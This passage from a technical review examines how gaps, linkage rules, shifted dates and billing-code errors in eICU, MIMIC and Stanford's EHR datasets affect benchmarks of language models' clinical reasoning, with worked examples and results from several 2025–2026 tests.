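A total of −2 gives a 12% risk of death, and 0 gives 50%. The APACHE score that papers often quote is a separate points total for physiology, age and chronic illness. Its median in eICU is 49 for patients who survived and 84 for those who died in the hospital, according to *Curation and description of a blood glucose management and nutritional support cohort* by Fitzgerald, Perez-Concha and colleagues.

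Hospitals use APACHE to compare their results fairly. If the formula predicts 90 deaths among a hospital's 1,000 patients and 70 die, the hospital has done better than expected for patients that ill, even if another hospital with healthier patients had only 50 deaths. APACHE is also a useful baseline for AI tests, because if a language model predicts death no better than a formula from 2006, its score is poor evidence of clinical reasoning.

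The estimate needs a full day of data, so a test with a cut-off at 12:00 on the first day has to hide it from the model. It is also missing for 64,623 stays, or 32%. The formula doesn't apply to burns patients, some transplant patients, people who return to the ICU during the same hospital stay, or stays of less than four hours. Other patients have no estimate because staff recorded no admission diagnosis on the first day.

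Patients with APACHE data also tend to have better records. In *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, Mikkelsen (2026) looked at the tenth of stays with the fewest nurse-charted heart rates. This group included 38.3% of the stays without APACHE measurements and 7.1% of the others. A test limited to patients with an APACHE score will therefore leave out many poorly documented patients.

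### What remains of the notes

Doctors using eCareManager wrote admission notes, progress notes, procedure notes and consultations. To protect privacy, eICU omits the free text of these notes and keeps only what the doctors selected from drop-down menus. The same applies to physical examinations, so if a doctor chose "Performed-Free Text", eICU shows that an examination took place but not what the doctor found. eICU also omits free-text instructions on drug orders. A few short typed entries remain, such as the names of allergies.

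The `note` table has rows for more than 80% of stays at 166 of the 208 hospitals, so counting rows can make eICU seem to have plenty of notes. Sauer, Dam and colleagues (2022) call these entries "deconstructed notes" in *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets*.

This rules out most of the language tasks that researchers can set on MIMIC. They can't use eICU to test whether a model can summarise a progress note, supply a doctor's assessment from the findings above it, or keep the doubt in a phrase like "possible pneumonia". They also have no discharge summary to compare with the model's final diagnosis. The model has to work from table rows, or from sentences a program has generated from them. Researchers can still ask it to interpret trends, estimate risks or query the tables. But if it explains why a patient needed a pacemaker, they can't compare its explanation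 with one from the patient's doctors.

### How completeness varies by hospital

Pollard and colleagues worked out, for each table, what share of a hospital's ICU stays had any data. These are their results for ten of the tables, as numbers of hospitals out of 208:

| Table | No stays | Under 20% | 20–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lab` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 200 |
| `vitalPeriodic` | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 194 |
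| `nurseCharting` | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 192 |
| `pastHistory` | 1 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 161 |
| `diagnosis` | 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 158 |
| `medication` | 34 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 150 |
| `treatment` | 13 | 7 | 27 | 24 | 137 |
| `admissionDrug` (drugs taken before the ICU) | 86 | 51 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| `infusionDrug` | 56 | 34 | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| `microLab` (cultures) | 186 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

eICU contains almost no culture results because staff had to enter them by hand. This is a serious gap, since sepsis is the largest group of admission diagnoses. A model choosing an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis will rarely have a record of which bacteria grew.

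Coverage figures are an imperfect measure of how complete the records are. Many ICU patients never need a continuous drip, so `infusionDrug` would have low coverage even if every hospital had submitted all its data. `pastHistory` has nearly complete coverage, but a stay counts as covered if it has a single entry, and detailed histories are uncommon. Staff more reliably recorded conditions that affect severity scores, such as cirrhosis, chronic kidney failure and a weakened immune system.

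The `medication` table lists drug orders, and eICU has no equivalent of MIMIC-IV's barcode scans to confirm that a patient received the drug. At most hospitals, the pharmacy's system sends an order to eCareManager once a pharmacist has verified it. At hospitals without this connection, eICU staff may enter only some of the patient's drugs, according to the Lab for Computational Physiology's *medication* page. Orders are also often incomplete, and a study of insulin by Fitzgerald and colleagues found the type, dose and frequency together in only 20.7% of rows.

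The `infusionDrug` table covers continuous drips and has at least some data from 152 hospitals, but the dose may be missing. The Lab for Computational Physiology's *infusionDrug* page gives the example of nitroglycerin running at 3 mL an hour from a bag with 50 mg in 250 mL. The concentration is 0.2 mg per mL, so the patient receives 0.6 mg an hour, or 10 micrograms a minute. Many hospitals' systems send only the rate in mL an hour, so the row would look the same if the bag had contained 100 mg and the patient had received twice the dose. In the PhysioNet demo, several rows show magnesium running at about 25 mL an hour, with the amount of drug and the volume of fluid left blank.

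### What an absent row can mean

Suppose the invented woman with the fever and low blood pressure is a patient at one of these hospitals, and `infusionDrug` has no row showing that she received norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. If a test asks whether she was receiving it at 12:00, the program that writes the reference answers puts "no" because it finds no row.

That answer is right if her doctors gave her only fluids. But a nurse may have started the drug and, in a busy hour, never charted it. Or the nurse charted it correctly in the hospital's own system, and that system sends no infusion data to Philips. The row would be absent in all three cases: not done, not recorded, not transmitted. (Occasionally there is another explanation, because the makers deleted rows whose text might have identified someone.)

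If the hospital has no infusion rows for any patient, the missing row is no evidence of whether she received norepinephrine. If the hospital regularly sent norepinephrine rows for other patients, the missing row makes it more likely that she didn't receive the drug. An entry in `treatment` for a drug to raise blood pressure would suggest that she did, but the Lab for Computational Physiology's *treatment* page warns users not to take a missing entry as evidence that a patient went without the treatment. A model's best possible answer might be that the record cannot settle the question, but this test would mark that answer wrong.

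Some care missing from eICU's records was almost certainly given. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 34 hospitals, with 10,318 ICU stays, that had no record of any patient eating, drinking or receiving nutrition through a tube or a vein. ICU nurses don't leave a patient's heart rate unchecked for a day, yet Mikkelsen found that 6.7% of stays lasting at least a day had no nurse-charted heart rate in the first 24 hours, compared with 0.1% in MIMIC-IV.

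It is harder to tell whether missing data were never recorded or just never transmitted. At 8 of the 68 hospitals with the most usable stays, the typical patient had fewer than 12 nurse-charted heart rates in 24 hours, and at three of those eight, only 3. Mikkelsen thinks these hospitals more likely sent only part of their charts than had nurses who charted so rarely, but the data can't confirm this.

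### How users deal with the gaps, and how ill the patients are

Many researchers leave out hospitals or patients with poor records. *Association of body temperature and mortality in critically ill patients*, for example, uses only hospitals whose records of fluid intake and output are at least 95% complete. This makes the data more reliable but changes which patients the results describe.

*Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (2026) shows how large that change can be. The study needed six measurements of organ function for every patient. Bilirubin, a test of the liver, was missing for 64% of stays, and a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen for 76.5%. Keeping only complete cases removed 133,684 of 148,532 stays. Of the remaining patients, 17.0% died, compared with a hospital death rate of 9.0% in eICU as a whole, probably because doctors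 order these tests mainly for patients they are worried about.

As a group, eICU patients are less ill than those in other ICU datasets. Of the four datasets Sauer and colleagues compared, eICU had the lowest ICU death rate, at 5.5%, compared with 8.6% in MIMIC-IV and 9.9% in a dataset from Amsterdam. Its patients also received the least intensive treatment, with 21% on a ventilator and 12% given drugs to raise blood pressure, compared with 83% and 69% in Amsterdam.

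The death rates are more reliable than the treatment rates, because eICU lacks the ICU outcome for only 34 stays. The treatment rates are probably too low. Essay and colleagues found treatment records of a breathing tube for 8,565 patients, but only 1,004 had entries for both its insertion and its removal. The 12% will also leave out some patients who received drugs to raise their blood pressure, because eICU has no infusion data from 56 hospitals.

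The type of hospital may explain part of the difference in severity. About three-quarters of eICU stays were at non-teaching hospitals, and in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, Kwong, O'Halloran and colleagues advise caution in applying eICU results to the large specialist centres that take the sickest patients. Half of eICU stays also last less than 1.6 days, so a test built from a random sample of stays will have few cases in which the evidence develops over several days.

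## How a patient's records are joined across time

To test whether an AI can tell if a patient's kidneys have got worse since her last admission, the test's builders need to know which admissions are hers, which came first and how long passed between them. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV include all of this. eICU links a patient's hospital stays, but often doesn't show their order and never shows the time between them.

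### Patient, admission and ICU stay

Record linkage means joining the entries that belong to the same patient. It depends on identifiers, which are numbers that stand for a patient, a hospital admission or an ICU stay. All three datasets have all three levels, under different names:

| Level | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | `subject_id` | `subject_id` | `uniquepid` |
| Hospital admission | `hadm_id` | `hadm_id` | `patientHealthSystemStayID` |
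| ICU stay | `icustay_id` | `stay_id` | `patientUnitStayID` |

In MIMIC-IV, a patient's `subject_id` replaces the hospital's medical record number and stays the same across admissions. A researcher can collect every row with that `subject_id`, group the rows into admissions by `hadm_id`, and use `stay_id` to find the bedside data from each ICU stay.

The companion datasets are linked less closely. According to the MIMIC documentation, the record of an emergency visit includes the number of the admission that immediately followed it. A chest X-ray is linked only by patient number, so researchers have to match it to an admission by date.

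Two descriptions of MIMIC give different rules for when a new ICU stay begins. Johnson and colleagues write that a move between ICU beds is part of the same stay, but a patient who leaves the ICU and comes back gets a new stay number, even if she left only for a planned procedure. According to MIMIC's *Patient identifiers* page, a patient who returns within 24 hours keeps the old number. The first description comes with the current release, so it is more likely to fit the current data. In a test of predicting which patients will need to return to the ICU, the first rule can lead to someone who went to the operating theatre and came back as planned being counted as a return.

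Even within a stay, events can appear in the wrong order. Nurses used to chart by the hour on paper, and MIMIC warns that staff still often chart an observation from 04:23 as 04:00. If a nurse gives a sedative at 04:10 and checks the patient's level of consciousness at 04:23, the record may show the drowsiness before the drug that caused it. (Heart rate, blood pressure and other continuous vital signs usually have exact times.)

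### Shifted dates in MIMIC

To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV's makers shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which puts them between 2100 and 2200. This date shifting preserves the time between records, so two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. The same shift applies to the patient's notes, emergency visits and X-rays.

Each patient also has an anchor year, which is one of the patient's shifted years, and an anchor year group, the three-year period in which that year really fell. Suppose the invented woman with the fever had one earlier admission, in the shifted year 2158. Her anchor year is 2158, her group is 2011–2013 and her anchor age is 65. Her stay with the fever is three years later, in 2161, so it really took place between 2014 and 2016, when she was about 68. If the shifted admission dates are 3 March 2158 and 10 June 2161, the real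 admissions were also 1,195 days apart.

The researcher can't tell which of the three years it was. This can matter for a test because the hospital introduced barcode scanners for drugs between 2014 and 2016. If her record has no scan for an antibiotic, her ward may not have had a scanner yet. If a treatment guideline changed in 2015, nobody can tell whether her doctors were following the old or the new version.

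MIMIC-IV also hides the month and the day of the week. A doctor will think of influenza sooner for a fever in January than for one in July, but the record given to a model doesn't include the season.

Suppose a man also has the anchor year 2158 but is in the 2017–2019 group, and both patients have an admission dated 10 June 2161. Hers was between 2014 and 2016 and his was between 2020 and 2022, so only he could have had Covid-19. Even if both patients were in the 2011–2013 group, their admissions could be more than two years apart, and either could have come first. Researchers therefore can't work out how full the ICU was on a given night or whether an infection was spreading between patients. They can train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones, but only in three-year blocks.

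Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that dates in MIMIC-III keep the day of the week and the season but hide the year. They made the opposite compromise in MIMIC-IV because researchers turned out to be more interested in how care changes over the years. They also say the year in MIMIC-IV has some added noise, so a date at the edge of a range is uncertain.

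A date shifted into the future, such as 2161, may confuse a model. Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning* by replacing dates and times with intervals, such as "12 minutes later". MIMIC-IV also alters ages, giving everyone over 89 in the anchor year the age 91. In MIMIC-III, such patients appear to be over 300 years old.

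### Minutes instead of dates in eICU

eICU has no dates, even shifted ones. Because it counts minutes from the start of each ICU stay, a patient with two stays has two separate clocks. eICU's *patient* page gives the example of someone with two ICU stays during one hospital admission. The first three rows of this table are in the data, and the last three convert them to minutes from hospital admission:

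| | First ICU stay (number 10) | Second ICU stay (number 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission, on the ICU clock | −720 | −5,040 |
| ICU discharge, on the ICU clock | 2,160 | 4,320 |
| Hospital discharge, on the ICU clock | 15,280 | 10,960 |
| ICU admission, on the hospital clock | 720 | 5,040 |
| ICU discharge, on the hospital clock | 2,880 | 9,360 |
| Hospital discharge, on the hospital clock | 16,000 | 16,000 |

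To convert a time to minutes since hospital admission, the researcher subtracts the time of hospital admission on the ICU clock. The patient first left the ICU at 2,160 − (−720) = 2,880 minutes and returned at 5,040 minutes, 36 hours later. Both columns give the same total of 16,000 minutes in the hospital, or about 11 days. Stay number 10 came before number 2, so the stay numbers don't show the order of the stays.

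If a test builder doesn't convert times within each stay to times within the whole admission, results can end up in the wrong order. A creatinine value from minute 2,000 of the first stay is from minute 2,720 of the admission, and one from minute 60 of the second stay is from minute 5,100. Sorting by the unconverted times puts the later value first, so a rise in creatinine would look like a fall.

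The conversion works only within one hospital admission. For separate admissions, eICU gives the year of discharge, the time of day and the patient's age in whole years, but no month or day. If the patient left the hospital once in 2014 and once in 2015, the order is clear, but the gap could be a few days or well over a year. If both discharges were in 2015, there is no systematic way to order them, according to the eICU documentation.

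reprodICU, a software project for preparing ICU data, makes an informed guess. It puts stays the patient survived before one in which she died, then sorts by year and by age. This settles some cases, but not two stays that a patient survived in the same year at the same age. If her creatinine was 1.1 in one of them and 2.3 in the other, her kidneys may have failed or recovered. A test that presents one stay as her history might be showing the model her future.

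### Faults that the makers repaired

MIMIC's developers have fixed a number of faults in how records are joined, several of them reported by users. A test built on an earlier version still has that version's errors until someone rebuilds it.

| Fault | Repair | Effect on a test item |
|---|---|---|
| 713,117 rows in `emar`, the table of drugs given, had no admission number | MIMIC-IV v2.2 | A search by admission missed doses that the patient received |
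| Some people had two patient numbers | MIMIC-IV v2.0 | Part of the patient's history was missing |
| Some ward stays counted as ICU stays, and some ICU stays did not | MIMIC-IV v1.0 | The test could include the wrong patients |
| Some laboratory tests changed code number in v3.0 | MIMIC-IV v3.1 | A search by the old number missed results or could find the wrong test |
| Dates inside notes had a different shift from dates in tables | MIMIC-III v1.4 | A model could not match a note to the laboratory results it mentioned |
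| Some observations belonged to two ICU stays at once | MIMIC-III v1.4 | A value could appear in a stay it did not come from |

The doses with no admission number fell outside the official admission and discharge times, although the hospital's raw data assigned them to an admission. Suppose a nurse had given the invented woman an antibiotic at 07:40, before her official admission at 08:00. A program that looked up doses by admission number would have missed it, and the reference answer to a test question about whether she had received an antibiotic by noon would have been "no". Version 2.2 supplies the admission number, but the time is still 07:40, so a program that keeps only events between admission and discharge will still miss the dose.

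Some people had more than one medical record number, so they ended up with more than one patient number. These duplicates split a patient's history and could put the same person in both the training and test data. New rules for merging numbers in v2.0 changed about 1% of stays. MIMIC's documentation describes the result as mostly an improvement, so a few people may still have two numbers.

Version 1.0 corrected the ICU stays, which required replacing every stay number. Any list of test cases published earlier by stay number therefore can't be used with that version. Version 2.0 changed about 700 more stays.

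A reassigned laboratory code can do more harm than a missing one, because a program may retrieve a plausible number from the wrong test with no sign of an error. In the forum thread *2020 OMOPed MIMIC project*, a contributor to an effort to convert MIMIC to a shared format reported that old code numbers seemed to have been reassigned to new items. Johnson and colleagues say they have checked that the laboratory codes in v3.1 match those in v2.2.

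### Limits that remain

Researchers have no direct way to link a patient in MIMIC-III to the same patient in MIMIC-IV. The two datasets contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012, but the makers gave every patient a new number and a new date shift when they created MIMIC-IV. This is a loss for tests of clinical reasoning, which can't combine the doctors' daily notes that MIMIC-III has for some of those admissions with the improved structured data in MIMIC-IV. Researchers could perhaps match patients by their laboratory values, but that would combine the season from one dataset with the approximate year from the other and weaken the privacy protection that the separate shifts provide.

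The overlap also means that a model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may be tested on admissions it was trained on. To avoid this, Johnson and colleagues released a subset of MIMIC-III containing only patients from the older CareVue system, after removing 6,636 who also appear in MIMIC-IV. Those patients had survived long enough to return to the hospital, so removing them raises the death rate in the subset, and a test of death prediction on it will include too many deaths.

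Johnson and colleagues take dates of death from hospital and state records, and delete any that fall more than one year after a patient's last discharge from the hospital to protect privacy. If the invented woman last left the hospital in June 2161 and died in August 2162, her date of death is blank, just as it would be if she were still alive.

Because the year runs from the last discharge, follow-up is longer for patients who were readmitted. The woman's death in March 2162 would be about four years after her first admission. A man who was in the hospital only once, in 2158, and died two years later would have no recorded date of death. A program that read an empty field as "alive" would get him wrong if it were tested on whether each patient was alive three years after their 2158 admission. Questions about survival are reliable up to one year after discharge, unless the field is empty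 because the records don't include the death, as might happen if the patient had moved to another state.

Before v2.0, MIMIC-IV recorded only deaths in the hospital. That version added state death records, which raised the number of ICU patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844, so any test of one-year survival built on v1.0 has many wrong answers in its key. eICU records only whether the patient left the ICU and the hospital alive, so it can't be used for questions about survival after discharge.

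### The Stanford case for longer histories

Stanford HAI argues that, even if its records were joined perfectly, MIMIC doesn't follow patients for long enough to test how well AI manages chronic disease, makes predictions across several visits, or chooses the best course of care over time. To fill the gap, HAI's researchers released EHRSHOT, INSPECT and MedAlign, three datasets that together cover 25,991 patients from Stanford's own hospitals and clinics.

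EHRSHOT (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) contains the structured data of 6,739 patients from all departments, including people who never went to an ICU or an emergency department. The data cover 41.6 million events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions. Its 15 prediction tasks are meant mainly to test how well a model does after seeing only a few labelled examples. In three tasks, the model predicts whether a hospital stay will be long, whether the patient will need the ICU, or whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. In five it predicts an upcoming laboratory result, in six a new diagnosis in the next year, and in one the findings of a chest X-ray.

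According to Wornow and colleagues, EHRSHOT has 95.2 times as many encounters per patient as MIMIC-IV. This exaggerates the difference. EHRSHOT's roughly 137 visits per patient are about 95 times MIMIC-IV v2.2's 1.44 hospital admissions per patient, so the figure apparently compares visits of every kind with hospital admissions alone. EHRSHOT has only 2.3 times as many events per patient, because a few days in an ICU produce so much data. EHRSHOT's average timeline of 59 years is also misleading. Stanford's source data go back only to 1990, so the timeline seems to start at birth.

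(Visit counts from Stanford are inconsistent in any case. Stanford HAI gives 441,680 visits for the three datasets combined, but Wornow and colleagues give 921,499 for EHRSHOT alone.)

INSPECT has 23,248 CT scans, each with the radiologist's written conclusion and the patient's earlier history and later outcomes. MedAlign is the smallest of the three, with 275 patients, but it has 46,252 notes of 128 types, or about 168 per patient. Clinicians wrote its questions and instructions. Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* that many of these need only one fact, such as whether the patient smokes. Others, such as a request to summarize the patient's heart problems, require the whole record.

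None of the three fully replaces MIMIC. EHRSHOT leaves out all notes, so it can test whether a model correctly predicts a diagnosis of lupus within a year, but not whether the model's reasons resemble those of the patient's doctors. Some of its tasks also rely on very few patients, such as the 19 people in the lupus test set who receive the diagnosis. Kruse and colleagues therefore used both MIMIC-III and EHRSHOT. Models had to write the doctor's assessment and plan for the day with MIMIC-III and answer yes or no with EHRSHOT.

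MIMIC's bedside charts cover only the ICU stay, but its laboratory results and discharge summaries cover the whole admission, and MIMIC-IV has an average of 2.4 admissions for each patient who was ever admitted. Myers and colleagues therefore overstate how narrow MIMIC is when they describe its data as restricted to the ICU stay. Their broader point about the notes is stronger. MIMIC-IV has only discharge summaries and radiology reports, while in the records they used from another American hospital, stays of at least a week had more than 100 notes on average.

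### Tests built on repeated admissions

Patients average 2.4 admissions, but a small group has dozens, and test builders can select those patients. Four tests from 2026 try to measure reasoning across admissions in MIMIC-IV. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LEMMA-Bench, and the other three appear in *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) and *MedLoCoMo* (2026).

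| Test | Patients | Admissions per patient | What the model works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMMA-Bench | 91 | 8 to 39, average 12.7 | Laboratory results, prescriptions, summaries and radiology reports |
| ClinicalBench | 43 | 1 or 2 | Notes, or facts extracted from them |
| ClinTraceBench | 385 | At least 2 | Invented conversations based on structured data |
| MedLoCoMo | 100 | Average 29.7 | Invented conversations based on notes and structured data |

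LEMMA-Bench best addresses the Stanford criticism, at least on the length of records. Its patients' records cover 5.8 years on average and 13.9 years at most. Experts drafted the questions, an automated filter removed any that were unanswerable from the record or guessable without it, and experts then checked the rest twice. This left 188 multiple-choice questions, each with a cut-off time. Of these, 82 require one fact from a long history, 46 require several values over time, and 60 require combining evidence and guidelines from different specialties.

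The model Qwen 3.6 answered 70.5% of questions correctly when given the raw record. The best existing system for selecting and organising the history, which uses two model calls per question, raised this to 91.5%. MedCache, the researchers' own system, reached 93.6%, but the difference of about four questions is too small to show that it is better.

For nearly every system, the most common cause of errors was outdated information. In one case, the patient's latest clotting time was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave an earlier value, 102.8. A clinician who made this mistake might change the dose of a blood thinner unnecessarily.

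But both clotting times came from the same admission. Chan and colleagues classify a question as covering several times if it needs at least two values of the same measurement, even if they were taken a few hours apart. Choosing patients with at least eight admissions therefore makes the record long and confusing, but doesn't guarantee that a question requires more than one admission. For an additional test on eICU, they asked only about values within a single ICU stay, which avoids having to put hospital stays in order.

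ClinicalBench has "cross-admission" in its full title, but 11 of its 43 patients have only one admission, and the other 32 have two. Its 400 questions mainly test whether a model can tell from the notes if a condition is present or ruled out, current or past, and the patient's own or a relative's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.8% without patient data, 59.2% with all the notes, and 60.2% with Stinard's system, which extracts facts from the notes and selects them by question type.

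These scores are unreliable because a program generated most of the reference answers. When Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 questions, 56% of the reference answers were defective. Two outside physicians reviewed another sample and found defects in 61% to 64%. A common error was to read "history of heart failure" as meaning that the heart failure had resolved, when doctors normally use the phrase for a lasting condition. This error is especially damaging in a test of what is still true about a patient. Better evidence comes from 50 questions on which the outside physicians graded the model's answers directly. They agreed that the model was right on 24% without patient data and on 46% with Stinard's system.

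Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating most reference answers from the structured data. They chose patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease or heart disease and at least two admissions more than a week apart. A language model turned each history into a conversation between patient and clinician, and four models answered 6,271 questions about these conversations. With the full history, they did well on single facts and badly on anything that combined several visits:

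| Task in ClinTraceBench | Correct with the full history |
|---|---|
| Recall a treatment | 87–97% |
| Find a laboratory value by date | 78–84% |
| Compare two patients | 50–54% |
| Describe a trend over two to five visits | 26–47% |
| List the earlier findings that led to a later diagnosis | 19–28% |

The last task is the closest to clinical reasoning, but it has only 53 questions, and an answer that leaves out one finding scores zero. On trends, GPT-4o-mini did better without the record (33%) than with it (26%), which suggests it was mostly guessing. All four models are weaker than today's best, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

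ClinTraceBench also tests whether models decline to answer when they should, using 1,500 questions that the record can't answer. Models that saw only the last visit declined 88% to 99% of them, while models that saw the full history declined 70% to 91%. More history apparently gives a model more material for a plausible wrong answer. But a model that always declined would score 100%, so these results are meaningful only alongside the scores on questions that do have answers.

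MedLoCoMo mixes the two kinds of question and has by far the most admissions per patient. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88.4% of the answerable questions when the evidence was in one admission, but 39.9% when it was spread over several. It declined to answer about 90% of the unanswerable questions in both groups. The number of admissions may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. The questions about one admission cover things like the reason for a treatment, while the others are about how a disease progressed or how often something happened, which may be harder to answer in the ten words allowed.

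Both conversation-based tests also lose some of the difficulty of real records, because a model writing a conversation tends to produce clear, consistent sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may not reproduce the ambiguity, repetition and gaps of real clinical text. The questions in all four tests are mostly about finding facts and keeping them up to date. Revising a diagnosis requires this, but a model can do it well and still choose the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

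### Care outside the hospital

MIMIC-IV has very little data from the time patients spend outside the hospital, which is most of their lives, even for a patient with 30 admissions. Apart from some outpatient test results and measurements, it has no records from clinics, family doctors or other hospitals.

Suppose the invented woman's creatinine was 0.8 in 2158 and 1.1 when she arrived in 2161. In between, her family doctor may have found early kidney disease and started a drug to slow it. Or she may have spent a week in another hospital with kidney failure and recovered. In MIMIC-IV, both histories look like three years without illness. If a test includes a question about how her kidney function changed between the admissions, the reference answer will be "a slight rise in creatinine", which fits the two values but might miss the most important event.

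Discharge summaries fill some of the gaps, because they usually list a patient's past illnesses and the drugs taken at home. These accounts are second-hand, and the released summaries stop in 2019. The longest record in LEMMA-Bench spans 13.9 years, which is longer than the period from 2008 to 2019, so it must include years with no summaries. MedLoCoMo leaves out admissions without a summary, so its history of a patient can end while the patient is still coming to the hospital.

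Choosing patients with many admissions also changes who is in the test. Someone whose diabetes is under control may see a doctor four times a year and never be admitted to the hospital. Patients with dozens of admissions are those whose treatment kept failing or whose illness was unusually severe. Their records test whether a model can follow a series of emergencies, rather than the steady adjustments that keep most patients with a chronic disease at home.

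EHRSHOT includes those clinic visits, but only at Stanford. If a patient has her heart operation in another city, neither dataset has the surgeon's records.

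## Diagnosis labels and missing entries

The three datasets contain millions of diagnoses, but nobody has systematically checked whether the patients had the conditions listed. Doctors and coders entered the diagnoses for treatment and billing. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) estimates that having two professional coders each check all 52,726 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, at five minutes per summary, would take about 115 weeks and cost about $316,000. Even then, the coders could only confirm what the doctors had written, not whether the doctors were right.

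Test builders usually take diagnosis labels from the billing codes, calculate them from laboratory values or extract them from the notes. Some use the doctors' treatment decisions or ask experts to review the cases. The same patient can be labelled as having a disease under one method but not another.

### From discharge summary to billing code

Suppose the invented woman's discharge summary ends with "septic shock, possible pneumonia, acute kidney injury". After she goes home, a coder picks a code for each condition from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and each code becomes a row in MIMIC-IV's `diagnoses_icd` table. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, each row contains the patient number, admission number, rank, code and ICD version.

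The diagnosis row has no timestamp. The woman's creatinine was 1.1 when she arrived, so most of the damage to her kidneys happened in the hospital, but the row would look the same if she had arrived with kidney failure. American hospitals flag whether each condition was present on admission, but MIMIC-IV leaves that flag out. Including it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that coders add the flag after choosing the codes, so it doesn't show what the doctors knew on the first day.

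Billing codes don't record when a condition occurred, which affects a widely used test in which a model must identify 25 acute conditions from the data of an ICU stay. The test takes its labels from these codes, and *LLM4EHR* (2026), which rebuilt the test on MIMIC-IV, notes that they apply to the whole hospital stay. If the woman had a heart attack on the ward on day 6, two days after leaving the ICU, her heart attack label would be positive. A model that saw only her ICU data and answered "no" would be marked wrong even though it had read the data correctly.

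The row also doesn't record how certain the diagnosis was. Under American coding guidelines, hospitals code an inpatient's "probable", "suspected" or "possible" diagnosis at discharge as if it were established, as RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* explains, so the woman's "possible pneumonia" is coded as pneumonia. (Searle and colleagues write that coders can't code a "possible" diagnosis, which contradicts the American rule, but they work in London, where the rules may differ.) The American rule doesn't apply to outpatient services. The diagnoses in MIMIC-IV-ED are also billing codes that coders assign after the visit, according to MIMIC's *The diagnosis table*, so a patient sent home from the emergency department with "possible pneumonia" may have only a code for a cough.

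Payment can also influence the codes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build prediction models, warns that hospitals may code too few conditions or too many, and that some codes record diseases that doctors considered but ruled out. Coding practice also changes over time. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, partway through the period MIMIC-IV covers, and there was no code for Covid-19 before 2020.

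### How often the codes are wrong

Searle and colleagues looked for missing codes in MIMIC-III. They found a list of discharge diagnoses in 92% of the discharge summaries. They used a program called MedCAT to convert the listed diagnoses into codes, then compared these with the codes the hospital had billed. They covered the 400 most common codes, which make up 76% of all codes assigned. For each of the ten most common codes, between 0% and 35% of cases appeared to be missing. High blood pressure, the most common, had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%.

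A qualified coder and a doctoral student checked samples of the program's work and judged 88% of the apparently missing codes correct. The rest were the program's mistakes, although the researchers dropped the codes that failed this check before calculating their results. Some of the other omissions may not be real either. If the list has only "sepsis", the original coder may have found the bacterium named elsewhere in the notes and used a more specific code.

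The 35% figure is the highest estimate for any of the ten codes, and it covers only missing codes. The study couldn't measure how often coders billed for conditions that patients didn't have. Doctors don't repeat every condition in the final list, and MedCAT found only about 10% of all assigned codes there, so a code with no match in the list may still be right. Patients with longer lists had more missing codes, which suggests that the labels are least complete for the most complicated cases.

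Billing codes leave out some information almost completely. Schwethelm and colleagues found at least one allergy in the discharge summaries of 169,595 MIMIC-IV admissions, but only 2,211 admissions had a billing code for an allergy. A test that took a missing code to mean "no allergy" would be wrong about nearly all of these admissions.

Codes that look unsupported can turn out to be right. In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) collected MIMIC-IV codes for which two language models had found no evidence in the discharge summary, and asked people with medical training to reread the summaries. These reviewers accepted one code for kidney failure, although the summary excerpt never mentioned the kidneys, because the patient was taking calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide, a combination that suggests advanced kidney disease. The inference is plausible, though furosemide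 is also a standard drug for heart failure.

The finished test has 352 codes that the readers confirmed and 471 that they found unrelated to the summary. The researchers had added many of the unrelated codes as decoys. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had an F1 score of 0.62. F1 combines the share of supported codes that a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues chose codes that two models had already failed on, so their results don't show how common wrong codes are in MIMIC-IV.

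The choice of label can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave five models the history, laboratory and imaging sections of 300 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. OpenAI's o3 matched the doctor's written diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 79%. But o3 matched the billing codes for the same patients in only 45.3% of cases. Part of the drop comes from having to produce an exact code number. The scoring behind the 90% was also lenient, because a program counted any sufficiently similar phrase as a match.

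Researchers can add further errors when they turn codes into labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examined a set of MIMIC X-rays whose labels came from a keyword search of code titles. The label "lung cancer" matched a malignant tumour in any organ, and other matches included family history, screening and vaccination. Only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission. Another 32.0% had labels from a later admission, so a model could be marked wrong for missing a disease the patient didn't have yet.

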